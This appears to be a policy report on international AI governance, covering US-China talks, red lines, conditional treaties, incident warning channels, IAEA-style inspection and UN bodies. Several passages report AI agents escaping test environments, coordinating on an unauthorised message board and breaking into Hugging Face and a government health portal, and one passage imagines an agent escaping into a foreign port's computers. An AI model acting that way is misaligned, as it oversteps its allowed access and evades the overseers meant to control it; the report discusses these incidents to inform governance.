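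| Keep humans in control of nuclear and other military decisions | High for nuclear launches, low for other weapons | Very low | High for nuclear launches, mixed for the rest | Accidental war |
| Keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and criminals | Medium | Medium | High | Biological attacks and major cyberattacks |
| Have outsiders test models before release | Medium | High for whether a test took place, lower for its quality | Mixed | Misuse of released models |
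| Prohibit certain uses or capabilities | Varies | Mostly low | Mixed | Potentially large, depending on the list |
| Limit the size of training runs | High | Difficult without inspectors | Low at present | Loss of control and racing |

The limit on training would reduce the most risk, but the United States and China currently have the least interest in accepting it. They have the most interest in a rule on incident warnings, which would reduce the least risk. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is easy to state but hard to check, because no government will show a rival the software in its command system.

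Keeping dangerous tools from terrorists seems the easiest goal to agree on, since every government fears them, but the rules needed to achieve it are harder to negotiate. If a model can help people make biological weapons, the obvious rule is to ban its release for download. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the best downloadable models are Chinese and that China is using them to build goodwill abroad. A ban would therefore disadvantage China more than the United States. Requiring developers to protect unreleased models from theft would affect the two countries more equally.

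Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed treaty proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that nobody yet knows how to make pre-release tests both reliable and comprehensive. For example, a model that cannot answer hard questions about viruses probably cannot help anyone build one, but a model may answer them all and still be little use to a beginner in a laboratory.

### Red lines

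A red line is a use or capability of AI that the parties prohibit outright. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel Prize winners, backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched during the UN General Assembly. Its supporters asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. With less than four weeks left, governments are far from such an agreement.

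The call left governments to choose the lines, but its organisers gave examples. Some concern how people use AI, such as putting it in charge of nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others concern what a system does by itself, such as copying itself to new computers without permission.

A government chooses whether to hand a launch decision to a machine, but a company can cross a capability line by accident, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. A ban on models that can copy themselves would therefore have to specify what a developer must do if it discovers it has built one. The ban would also need a test for the capability, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has a definition of capability levels that developers could not game.

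Governments also disagree about which uses to prohibit. China's government uses AI to watch its citizens, so it would probably reject a ban on mass surveillance. The United States and Russia both oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. A list of prohibited uses that every major power accepts may cover only things that none of them plans to do.

### A treaty with a trigger

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, in which the strictest duty applies only if tests find a danger. Government AI safety institutes would first set a compute threshold and revise it as training methods improve. The proposals they review set their lowest thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations. Above the threshold, a public institute would test each model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. If the institute found an unacceptable risk,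 such as loss of control or misuse, member governments would have to make sure development paused.

Crossing the threshold leads only to testing, and the institute's finding triggers the pause. The treaty would ideally also cover military models, and it makes no exception for an international laboratory.

A rule that requires a pause only if tests find a danger could attract governments that disagree about how likely that is. Suppose each country would lose 20 units from a pause. A sceptical government that sees a 5% chance of the tests ever requiring one expects to lose only 1 unit by signing. A worried government that sees a 50% chance expects to lose 10, but it also expects the pause to prevent a disaster. If the tests did find a danger, though, the sceptical government would face the full loss of 20 and have a strong motive to dispute the result.

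The proposal doesn't make clear what happens when a test is inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues want institutes to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but they require a pause when an institute determines that it does pose one. An inconclusive test would stop a project if developers have to prove safety, but not if institutes have to prove danger. Since tests cannot yet show that a model is safe, requiring proof of safety might amount to a ban on the largest models, while requiring proof of danger might stop nothing until someone had been hurt.

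The rules would also need to define "unacceptable" risk with a number. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that institutes could ask developers to show that the risk stays below a set level, as other dangerous industries do. The US nuclear regulator, for example, aims to keep the chance of severe damage to a new reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on AI systems escaping control.

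Governments would also have to trust each other's testers. An institute will probably get deep access only to models from its own country, so China would have to accept an American institute's word that an American model was safe.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have started with much smaller commitments. In May 2024 their officials met in Geneva to discuss AI, without announcing any agreement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment. The United States had to change almost nothing, because its policy already required a human in such decisions. The commitment included no way to verify compliance.

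The next known official talks took place in September 2026, during trade consultations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling them the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. After Trump and Xi met in Washington, both governments announced on 26 September that they would create a channel for AI incidents. They also scheduled another AI dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

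The United States and China did not fully agree on what to call the subject. The American account of the visit used "super intelligence", while China says "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the American term and that countries could discuss the matter further, according to Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The choice of term matters for any written rule, because a duty to report incidents involving "super intelligence" could cover every chatbot or no existing system, depending on the definition. The next day the ministry said it was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump has rejected global AI rules altogether.

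On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also recalls that Trump agreed to the alert system in September but was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. There is still no public definition of an incident.

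Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same interview he also described the agreement as covering only "major" military actions. Some warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person, since a crew may have only seconds to respond. Using them this way would break a rule that covered any military decision, but probably not one that covered only major actions.

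The Chinese account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. It presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention military decisions or the incident channel. Udinmwen noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. So the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which both governments published, remains firmer than the broader one from Shenzhen.

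One news summary, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reported that the presidents had agreed on "minimum guardrails". Neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's account contains the phrase, so it is probably a journalist's description and not the name of an agreement. Neither government appears to have reported holding the separate AI dialogue planned for November, so it is unclear whether it took place.

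These results fit the prediction in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) that a sweeping agreement was unlikely but the two leaders might cooperate on a few of the worst risks. The Shenzhen meeting left other matters unresolved, including AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### How an incident warning would work

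The incident channel is the closest of these commitments to a working rule, but it still lacks a trigger, an agreed message and an agreed response.

Public health offers a model for the trigger. Under the International Health Regulations, a country has to notify the World Health Organization of an outbreak if it answers yes to at least two of four questions, including whether the event is unusual and whether it could spread abroad. It has 24 hours to do so after assessing the event. Four similar questions could work for AI:

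- Did the system do something serious that its operators had forbidden?
- Did the operators fail to stop it at once?
- Could it affect people or computers in another country?
- Did it cause, or nearly cause, deaths or major damage?

The break-in at Hugging Face would have qualified, because OpenAI's agents entered another company's systems and developers around the world use the site. A chatbot insulting a customer would not qualify. The questions would not cover the theft of a dangerous model, which would need its own trigger.

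Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and gets into the computers of a Chinese port. The company tells the US government, which answers yes to the first three questions. A duty officer in Washington then sends Beijing a short message saying when the agent escaped, which computers it has used, what it seems to be doing, whether the company can stop it, and that no government ordered the intrusion. The officer leaves out how the agent escaped, because somebody could copy the method.

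Beijing acknowledges the message within an hour, disconnects the affected computers and reports what it finds. Both sides hold off retaliating for a day while they compare evidence.

Beijing would have some doubt about the message, since an attacker could also claim an accident. Suppose Chinese officials first think there is a 70% chance that the intrusion was deliberate. They expect Washington to send a warning after 90% of real accidents and a false one after 20% of deliberate attacks. The chance of an attack with a warning is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the chance of an accident with a warning is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Once the message arrives, the probability of an attack falls to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.27), or about 34%.

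If no warning comes, by contrast, the probability of an attack rises to about 95% under the same assumptions. A working channel therefore makes a late report more dangerous, because Beijing could mistake a company's delay for hostility by its government. Governments would need a much shorter reporting deadline for cross-border incidents than the days that American state laws give developers.

An emergency line between governments also needs someone to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his US counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular test messages and an exchange about minor incidents every few months would help.

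A rule requiring governments to report AI accidents needs little enforcement in the case that matters most. A government whose company has accidentally attacked a nuclear power badly wants that country to believe it was an accident. It has much less reason to report an accident that nobody abroad has noticed, especially if the report would reveal a secret model.

### How an agreement would end

Governments are more willing to accept a rule if they know how they can leave it. Finke surveyed the exit terms of eight agreements.

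| Agreement | Duration | Notice needed to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years at first, now unlimited | Three months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985, with the Montreal Protocol | Unlimited | One year, after the first four years |
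| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | One year |

None of these agreements includes a test for whether it has achieved its purpose and could end. Their exit terms mainly cover a member that wants to leave early. That works for a ban on germ weapons, because the parties never expect to need such weapons, but it suits a limit on AI less well. Most people who want a limit on AI hope to lift it once developers know how to build more powerful systems safely.

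Finding the right condition for lifting a limit is difficult. Governments could wait for a period without serious accidents, but a country that wanted to keep the limit could stage an accident. Good behaviour by today's models would also be weak evidence of how stronger ones would behave. A council of experts might judge better, but governments could refuse to let it decide for them.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. He imagines that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap the computation used in AI training. The cap would last five years, while a new organisation proposed conditions for raising it. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties still disagreed after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or let it end.

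A member could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so members would be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready. If no outsider could catch up, he would not include any right to withdraw.

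A known end date would undermine cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fear of retaliation stops a state from cheating, and nobody can retaliate after the last year. Both states would therefore race in the final year, which removes the reason to hold back in the year before, and so on back to the first year. An agreement that might continue avoids this. If the parties renewed it every year with probability r, the earlier condition would become w × r ≥ 0.5. For a government that gives next year a weight of 0.9, the chance of renewal would have to be at least 56%. A fixed end does not cause this problem in an assurance game, because neither state wants to race while the other holds back.

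Four months is also short notice for the other members. A departing state could spend that time preparing to race, and it would keep its chips, which it could not do under the ban that Scher and colleagues propose. But if leaving is legal and easy, a government that changes its mind has less reason to cheat in secret, and it warns everyone else by giving notice.

### Whether small rules grow into stronger ones

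Rules that need no enforcement are mostly ones that governments find easy to keep, as Downs and colleagues would expect. They can still prevent disasters that nobody wants, such as a war over an accident. Rules that protect models from theft could also make a large attack by criminals less likely. But no rule of this kind would stop a government from racing to build superintelligence, so much of the case for starting with minimal rules depends on whether they can be expanded later.

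The record is mixed. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised only to study the ozone layer and share what they learned. Two years later they accepted limits on CFCs in the Montreal Protocol. In between, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and chemical companies began to expect a market for substitutes.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty did not expand in the same way. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and exploded more bombs after 1963 than before. Radioactive fallout had frightened the public, and much of the pressure for a complete ban faded once the fallout stopped. Governments did not agree on a complete ban until 1996. An AI agreement that prevented only the most visible accidents could weaken support for stricter rules in the same way.

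Incident reports could build support for limits on AI by providing evidence of harm, as the ozone hole did for limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that many people will support strict limits only after they see concrete harm, so they want reporting to start early. The ozone treaty began with research and added limits later, but Finke worries that AI is moving too fast for that order. He would set limits at the start and use research to decide when to relax them.

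An agreement can be drafted so that its rules are easier to strengthen later. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without every parliament having to ratify the change. An AI agreement could keep its definition of an incident, or its compute threshold, in an annex that the parties review every six months. The conditional treaty goes further, because a test result would replace the duty to submit to inspection with a duty to stop.

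Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could publish a definition of an AI incident and name the office in each capital that will respond. Neither step would require inspections or slow down any company.

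## Institutions that could set and oversee the rules

Two governments can run an emergency line by themselves, but stricter rules require somebody to keep the definitions up to date, check what members are doing and decide whether one of them has cheated. Governments could give these jobs to an existing body or a new one, or split them among several.

*International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies and 35 existing bodies that people commonly suggest as models. The proposals range from panels that would only establish facts to agencies that would enforce restrictions. The table compares six common designs, though governments could make each one stronger or weaker.

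| Design | Who decides | What it can demand | What follows a breach | How fast it can change a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Scientists whom governments appoint | Nothing | Nothing | It makes no rules, but can publish findings within months |
| Framework convention with later protocols | Member governments, usually by consensus | General duties first, specific limits later | Usually advice and help, sometimes loss of rights | Years for a new protocol, months for an adjustment if the treaty allows it |
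| Network of national AI institutes | The institutes and their governments | Voluntary cooperation | At most, exclusion from joint work | Weeks or months |
| Inspectorate | A board of governments | Declarations and access to sites | A report to a body that can impose penalties | Months for technical methods, years for new powers |
| Joint research body | A council of the states that pay for it | Money, staff and perhaps an end to rival projects | Loss of votes or access | At once inside its own laboratory |
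| Small club that expands | The founding members | Whatever they can agree on | Loss of the club's benefits | Months |

The plan by Trager and colleagues to certify countries combines an inspectorate with a club, because countries without a certificate would lose trade.

Slow procedures would do more damage to an AI agreement than to most others. Governments signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992 and agreed on emissions limits in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which took effect eight years later, in 2005. If the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, it would fall by a factor of about 6,500 in eight years. A compute threshold that started at 10²⁵ operations would then have to drop to about 1.5 × 10²¹ to cover the same capabilities.

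Members of the Montreal Protocol have a faster method: they can tighten an existing limit by a two-thirds vote that includes most of the richer members and most of the poorer ones. The change binds everyone, including those who voted against it, six months after they receive notice. In practice, the members have decided by consensus. An AI treaty could adjust its compute threshold the same way, but the United States and China probably wouldn't accept that other countries could outvote them.

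### A shared laboratory

People who propose a joint research body usually have in mind CERN, the European physics laboratory that twelve states founded in 1954. Its members share the costs, each has one vote on its council, and it publishes its results. If a joint AI laboratory published everything it learned, it would help others build dangerous systems. If its members kept their own projects, it would also be one more competitor in the race to develop advanced AI.

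In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed giving one international laboratory a monopoly on the most advanced AI. The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled uranium and carried out all dangerous nuclear work itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and they mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. According to one of them, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The United States would have kept its bombs until the new system was working, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop developing bombs before it had any. China would have the same grounds to object to an AI monopoly that started from American models on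 American soil.

### How inspectors report a nuclear breach

The International Atomic Energy Agency is the inspectorate people most often want to copy. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in February 2026 that the world "urgently" needs something like it for AI, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*.

A state that joins the non-proliferation treaty without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the agency and declare all its nuclear material. Inspectors then check the accounts, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. They try to notice in time if enough material for a bomb goes missing. The agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

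If the figures don't match or the state refuses access, the agency's director general tells its 35-state Board of Governors. The board can demand a special inspection. It can also find, by a simple majority, that the state has broken its agreement, and it must then report the breach to the UN Security Council. The agency can withdraw technical help and suspend a state's membership rights, but it cannot impose sanctions. The Security Council can impose them if nine of its fifteen members agree and none of the five permanent members vetoes the decision.

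In North Korea, the inspectors did their job. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the agency's board reported the country to the UN Security Council.

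The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. A 1994 deal with the United States then froze the known plutonium programme until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty, and the board reported it to the Council again in February 2003. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

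Iran's case moved slowly even before it reached the Council. An opposition group revealed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. While European governments negotiated with Iran, the board waited until September 2005 to find a breach and until February 2006 to report it. The first sanctions followed in December 2006, more than four years after the plant was revealed, and by then Iran had started enriching uranium.

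The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the veto in the UN Security Council. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back but not to stop their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites two months before the complaint, without waiting for the Council.

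An AI agreement could borrow the reversed veto. For example, a member's right to buy chips could lapse 30 days after inspectors reported a breach, unless the other members voted to keep it. This would prevent one government friendly to that member from blocking the penalty, but it wouldn't make chip sellers apply a penalty that their own governments rejected.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

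Hatz lists the usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which are that AI has uses throughout the economy, is harder to detect, comes mainly from private companies and changes quickly, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that a comparison can also be useful when it shows which methods won't work.

The atomic agency mainly inspects states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers that the non-proliferation treaty recognises, including the United States and China, accept inspections only at sites they choose. On this point the agency is an especially awkward model for an AI inspectorate, which would have to spend most of its time in those two countries.

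Hatz also describes an argument that the non-proliferation treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons. The closest AI equivalent would be an agreement between the United States and China to keep the most capable systems from everyone else. That may be easier to negotiate than limits on their own AI development, but it would do nothing about the race between them.

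The nuclear timetable would also be too slow for AI. The agency aims to find out within about a month if a state has diverted material that could go straight into a bomb. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips can perform 10²⁵ operations in 29 days, so inspectors on the same timetable might find a forbidden training run only as it ended.

Setting up an agency with effective inspection powers also takes time. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in July 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, which is faster than the "decade-long ratification arc" that Just Security attributes to it and warns against repeating. But its inspectors could not routinely check all of a country's nuclear material until the 1970s. They gained much wider access to undeclared sites only through a 1997 protocol, after they had missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. AI inspectors could face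 the same delay if governments created an agency quickly but then argued for years about what it could inspect.

### The UN's panel and Global Dialogue

The United Nations set up two AI bodies in August 2025, and neither has any power over a government or a company. One is a scientific panel of forty members, who serve as individuals for three years, with no more than two from the same country. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel cannot cover military AI, and its yearly report may inform policy but not prescribe it.

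The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works under a similar restriction, and governments still used its findings to negotiate. *International AI Institutions* gives two reasons why this may be harder for an AI panel. The climate panel built on almost two decades of earlier international assessments. Climate scientists also have plenty of data, while researchers who study AI often depend on what companies choose to share.

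A panel can at least work quickly. The UN panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, five months after the Assembly approved its members. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that by September the panel had also described how OpenAI's agents left their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face. This gave every government the same account of the incident within about two months, and many governments would have trusted an account from Washington or Beijing less.

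The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting open to all UN members. Stokel-Walker reports that delegations from 163 countries came to the first one, in Geneva in July. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists what Secretary-General António Guterres announced there, including a child safety pledge, a fund for AI and a network to help countries build their own AI skills. None of these limits what a frontier developer can do.

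Governments that want more can act before the scheduled review of both bodies in 2027 or 2028. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that any member can propose a General Assembly resolution at any time. The Assembly could pass one over American objections, as it did when it appointed the panel, but its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations.

### The Security Council and a one-year deadline

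The Security Council can make binding decisions. It held formal meetings on AI in July 2023 and December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). France called a session for 23 September 2026, the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, notes that the session followed a summer of incidents. In one of these, the Hugging Face break-in, investigators counted about 17,600 actions by AI agents over five days.

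The Council invited Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), all four wanted better international reporting of AI incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and a system for states to check each other's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to be required to share complete records of their agents' actions.

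Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports. According to Stanciuc, Bengio answered the companies' claim that competition forces them to hurry by saying that they have "told us they would slow down if they could" and that they can.

The Security Council's permanent members disagreed about what the UN should do. Xinhua reports that France's foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN. Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide its own controls. Michael Kratsios, for the United States, said fast progress was no reason to pause, and China's ambassador asked for equal attention to development and safety. Given these positions, the Council is unlikely to agree on binding limits soon. A resolution on terrorists'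 use of AI may be more realistic, since it would not restrict any permanent member's projects.

Two months later, on 23 November, Guterres ended an AI safety summit in Barbados by asking governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, Xinhua reports.

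Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline. The Global Dialogue meets in New York in 2027 and would be an obvious place to present a text. A year is probably enough for a declaration or a list of principles, but a binding framework would need the United States to change its position.

Other countries at the summit prioritized access to AI. Xinhua reports that its final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments and companies to invest in AI in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of shared chips to give every country some basic computing power. Poorer countries may therefore want access to AI in return for supporting limits on it, much as China and India wanted money in return for joining the ozone treaty.

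### A European treaty and a network of testers

One binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. Signatories include the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan, but not China. The convention takes effect after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. A year after it opened, it did not have enough ratifications.

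The convention is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it deals with harms such as discrimination by a government's software. Its members must assess the risks of AI systems and consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights. Each state can choose how to deal with private companies. The convention excludes national defence, so it would not cover a secret military project, and states need not apply it to work that protects their national security. It also mostly leaves out research on unreleased systems, which would exclude most work on a frontier model before its release.

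Members would report to a conference of all the parties, which could discuss problems but not impose penalties. Members could add protocols later, including, in principle, one on dangerous capabilities. However, the treaty exempts the systems that such a protocol would most need to cover, and a treaty without China would be poorly suited to negotiating limits on a race that includes China.

The network of national AI institutes is less formal and works more directly on the technical problem. It began in November 2024 with the European Union and nine countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members have tested models together to find out why their results differ. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word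 "safety" and reflects that the members mostly work out how to test AI.

The network has no treaty, and its members can't use it to give orders to companies or to each other. Money is also a problem. Britain gave its institute £100 million for its first two years, which is less than leading companies spend in a week, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026).

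Just Security proposes an emergency role for the institutes, including China's. They would have to exchange information within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from an AI system crossed a border. Its example is Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, which in December 2025 began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of people, including children, without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia banned it, and Britain, France, India and Brazil each started their own action. xAI then blocked such images only where they were illegal.

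China's membership would make the biggest difference, because the other members are mostly American allies that already share information, but it would be hard to arrange. Detailed test results can show how to misuse a model, and Hatz cites research which found that countries needed a lot of trust before they could share their more complex nuclear safety technology. Testing methods are easier to share than results, so they may be a better place to start.

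### Every country or only a few

The choice between these bodies depends partly on how many countries should belong. Under Barrett's theory, a small group is better because demanding agreements are harder to reach with many members. The United States and China alone have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The Pakistani lawyer Nighat Dad told Stokel-Walker that only a few AI companies and their home governments can slow the race down.

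*International AI Institutions* notes that small groups such as the G7 can also often decide faster because their members already agree on a lot. At the UN, seeking consensus can reduce a text to what the least willing government will accept. Wilkinson and colleagues report that critics said this of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on technology.

But excluded countries have less reason to follow rules they didn't help to write, and an AI agreement may need their cooperation. They could host data centres, resell chips or hire researchers whose work the members had banned. Hatz notes that critics of the nuclear regime accuse it of dividing the world into permanent ranks, and that a club of advanced AI states could do the same. Many governments are interested in AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main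 debate in September 2026 mentioned it, compared with five in 2022.

A small group of countries would also learn of fewer incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a health data portal run by the Australian government, which did not learn of it until September. Australia belongs to neither the G7 nor any pact between the United States and China. Suppose an incident affects computers in ten of the world's roughly 190 countries, chosen at random, and each affected government notices. The members of a ten-country reporting system would have only a 43% chance of learning about it, while the members of a 100-country system would almost certainly learn about it. The real difference is probably smaller, because incidents tend to affect rich countries with many computers, which are more likely to belong to a small group.

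These arguments support matching a body's membership to its job. A body that collects incident reports loses little by admitting everyone, since one unhelpful member can't stop the others from reporting. Limits on training need the participation of the states that do the training, and each additional member with a veto makes the rules harder to tighten. The Center on International Cooperation describes something like this already happening, with groups of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and UN talks all under way at once. The Paris Call is an example of a like-minded group.

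Clubs can grow, but existing members may keep others out. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what they would export. It now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004. New members need the consent of all existing members, and China has blocked India's application since 2016. An AI club could avoid this by publishing its conditions at the start and admitting any state that met them.

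Governments could also put large and small countries on one board without giving them equal power. The atomic agency reserves 13 of its board's 35 seats for the states with the most advanced nuclear technology, some of them chosen by region, and all its members elect the other 22. An AI board could reserve seats for the states with the most computing power and let other countries elect the rest. The United States and China would be guaranteed seats, but they would need other countries' votes to pass a decision.

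### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House in March 2026, doubt that better design will be enough. They argue that binding coordination may become possible only after an AI disaster, when doing nothing is worse for governments than agreeing. A crisis gives leaders less time to delay and makes it harder for opponents to block action.

After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, for example, governments took only until September to agree on two conventions, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping each other after them. They moved this fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency gave them somewhere to negotiate. The agency had also published guidelines on both subjects before the accident, and negotiators turned these into treaty text.

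The paper compares three later crises. In the financial crisis of 2008, banks failed in all the major economies at once, and everybody could see roughly why. Governments worked through existing bodies such as the G20, created the Financial Stability Board from an older forum, and wrote stricter rules for banks. The largest banks are now scored on how much damage their failure would do, and a high score automatically brings closer supervision and higher capital requirements. An AI treaty could similarly use test results to trigger stricter oversight automatically.

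In May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, locking files and demanding payment. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised how it responds to cyberattacks, but the attack led to few international rules because no international body had the authority or a plan to deal with it.

COVID-19 did far more damage than the financial crisis but led to less cooperation. Governments argued about where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and blamed each other. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers about equally, people trust the relevant experts, and suitable institutions already exist.

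Three cases can suggest such conditions but not establish them, especially since the researchers chose cases whose outcomes they already knew. The summer of 2026 is a small test of the argument. After OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, governments and companies agreed within months on the White House Accord, the Paris Call and a plan for an incident channel. None of these is a binding treaty, which fits the argument because the incidents killed nobody and did not hurt the major powers equally. The agreements also suggest that smaller shocks can lead to modest steps.

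The paper's main advice is to write treaty texts in advance. Governments would agree on the central duties, the technical language and how to handle violations, but leave the rest in separate parts to choose from to suit the crisis. Diplomats did something similar for hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The United States had a draft limit ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2016.

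Other preparations would not need a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues want the AI institutes to have formal emergency duties and teams of experts who can work across borders. They also want companies to build shutdown mechanisms into their systems, and governments to practise joint responses. Governments could start on most of these steps now, and they would be useful even if no treaty followed.

### If the first crisis comes too late

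Waiting for a crisis before setting rules assumes that the first disaster will be large enough to change governments' minds but small enough to recover from. Governments could learn from Chernobyl because the damage was limited, but an AI system that had escaped human control and spread to computers around the world might leave nobody able to write rules.

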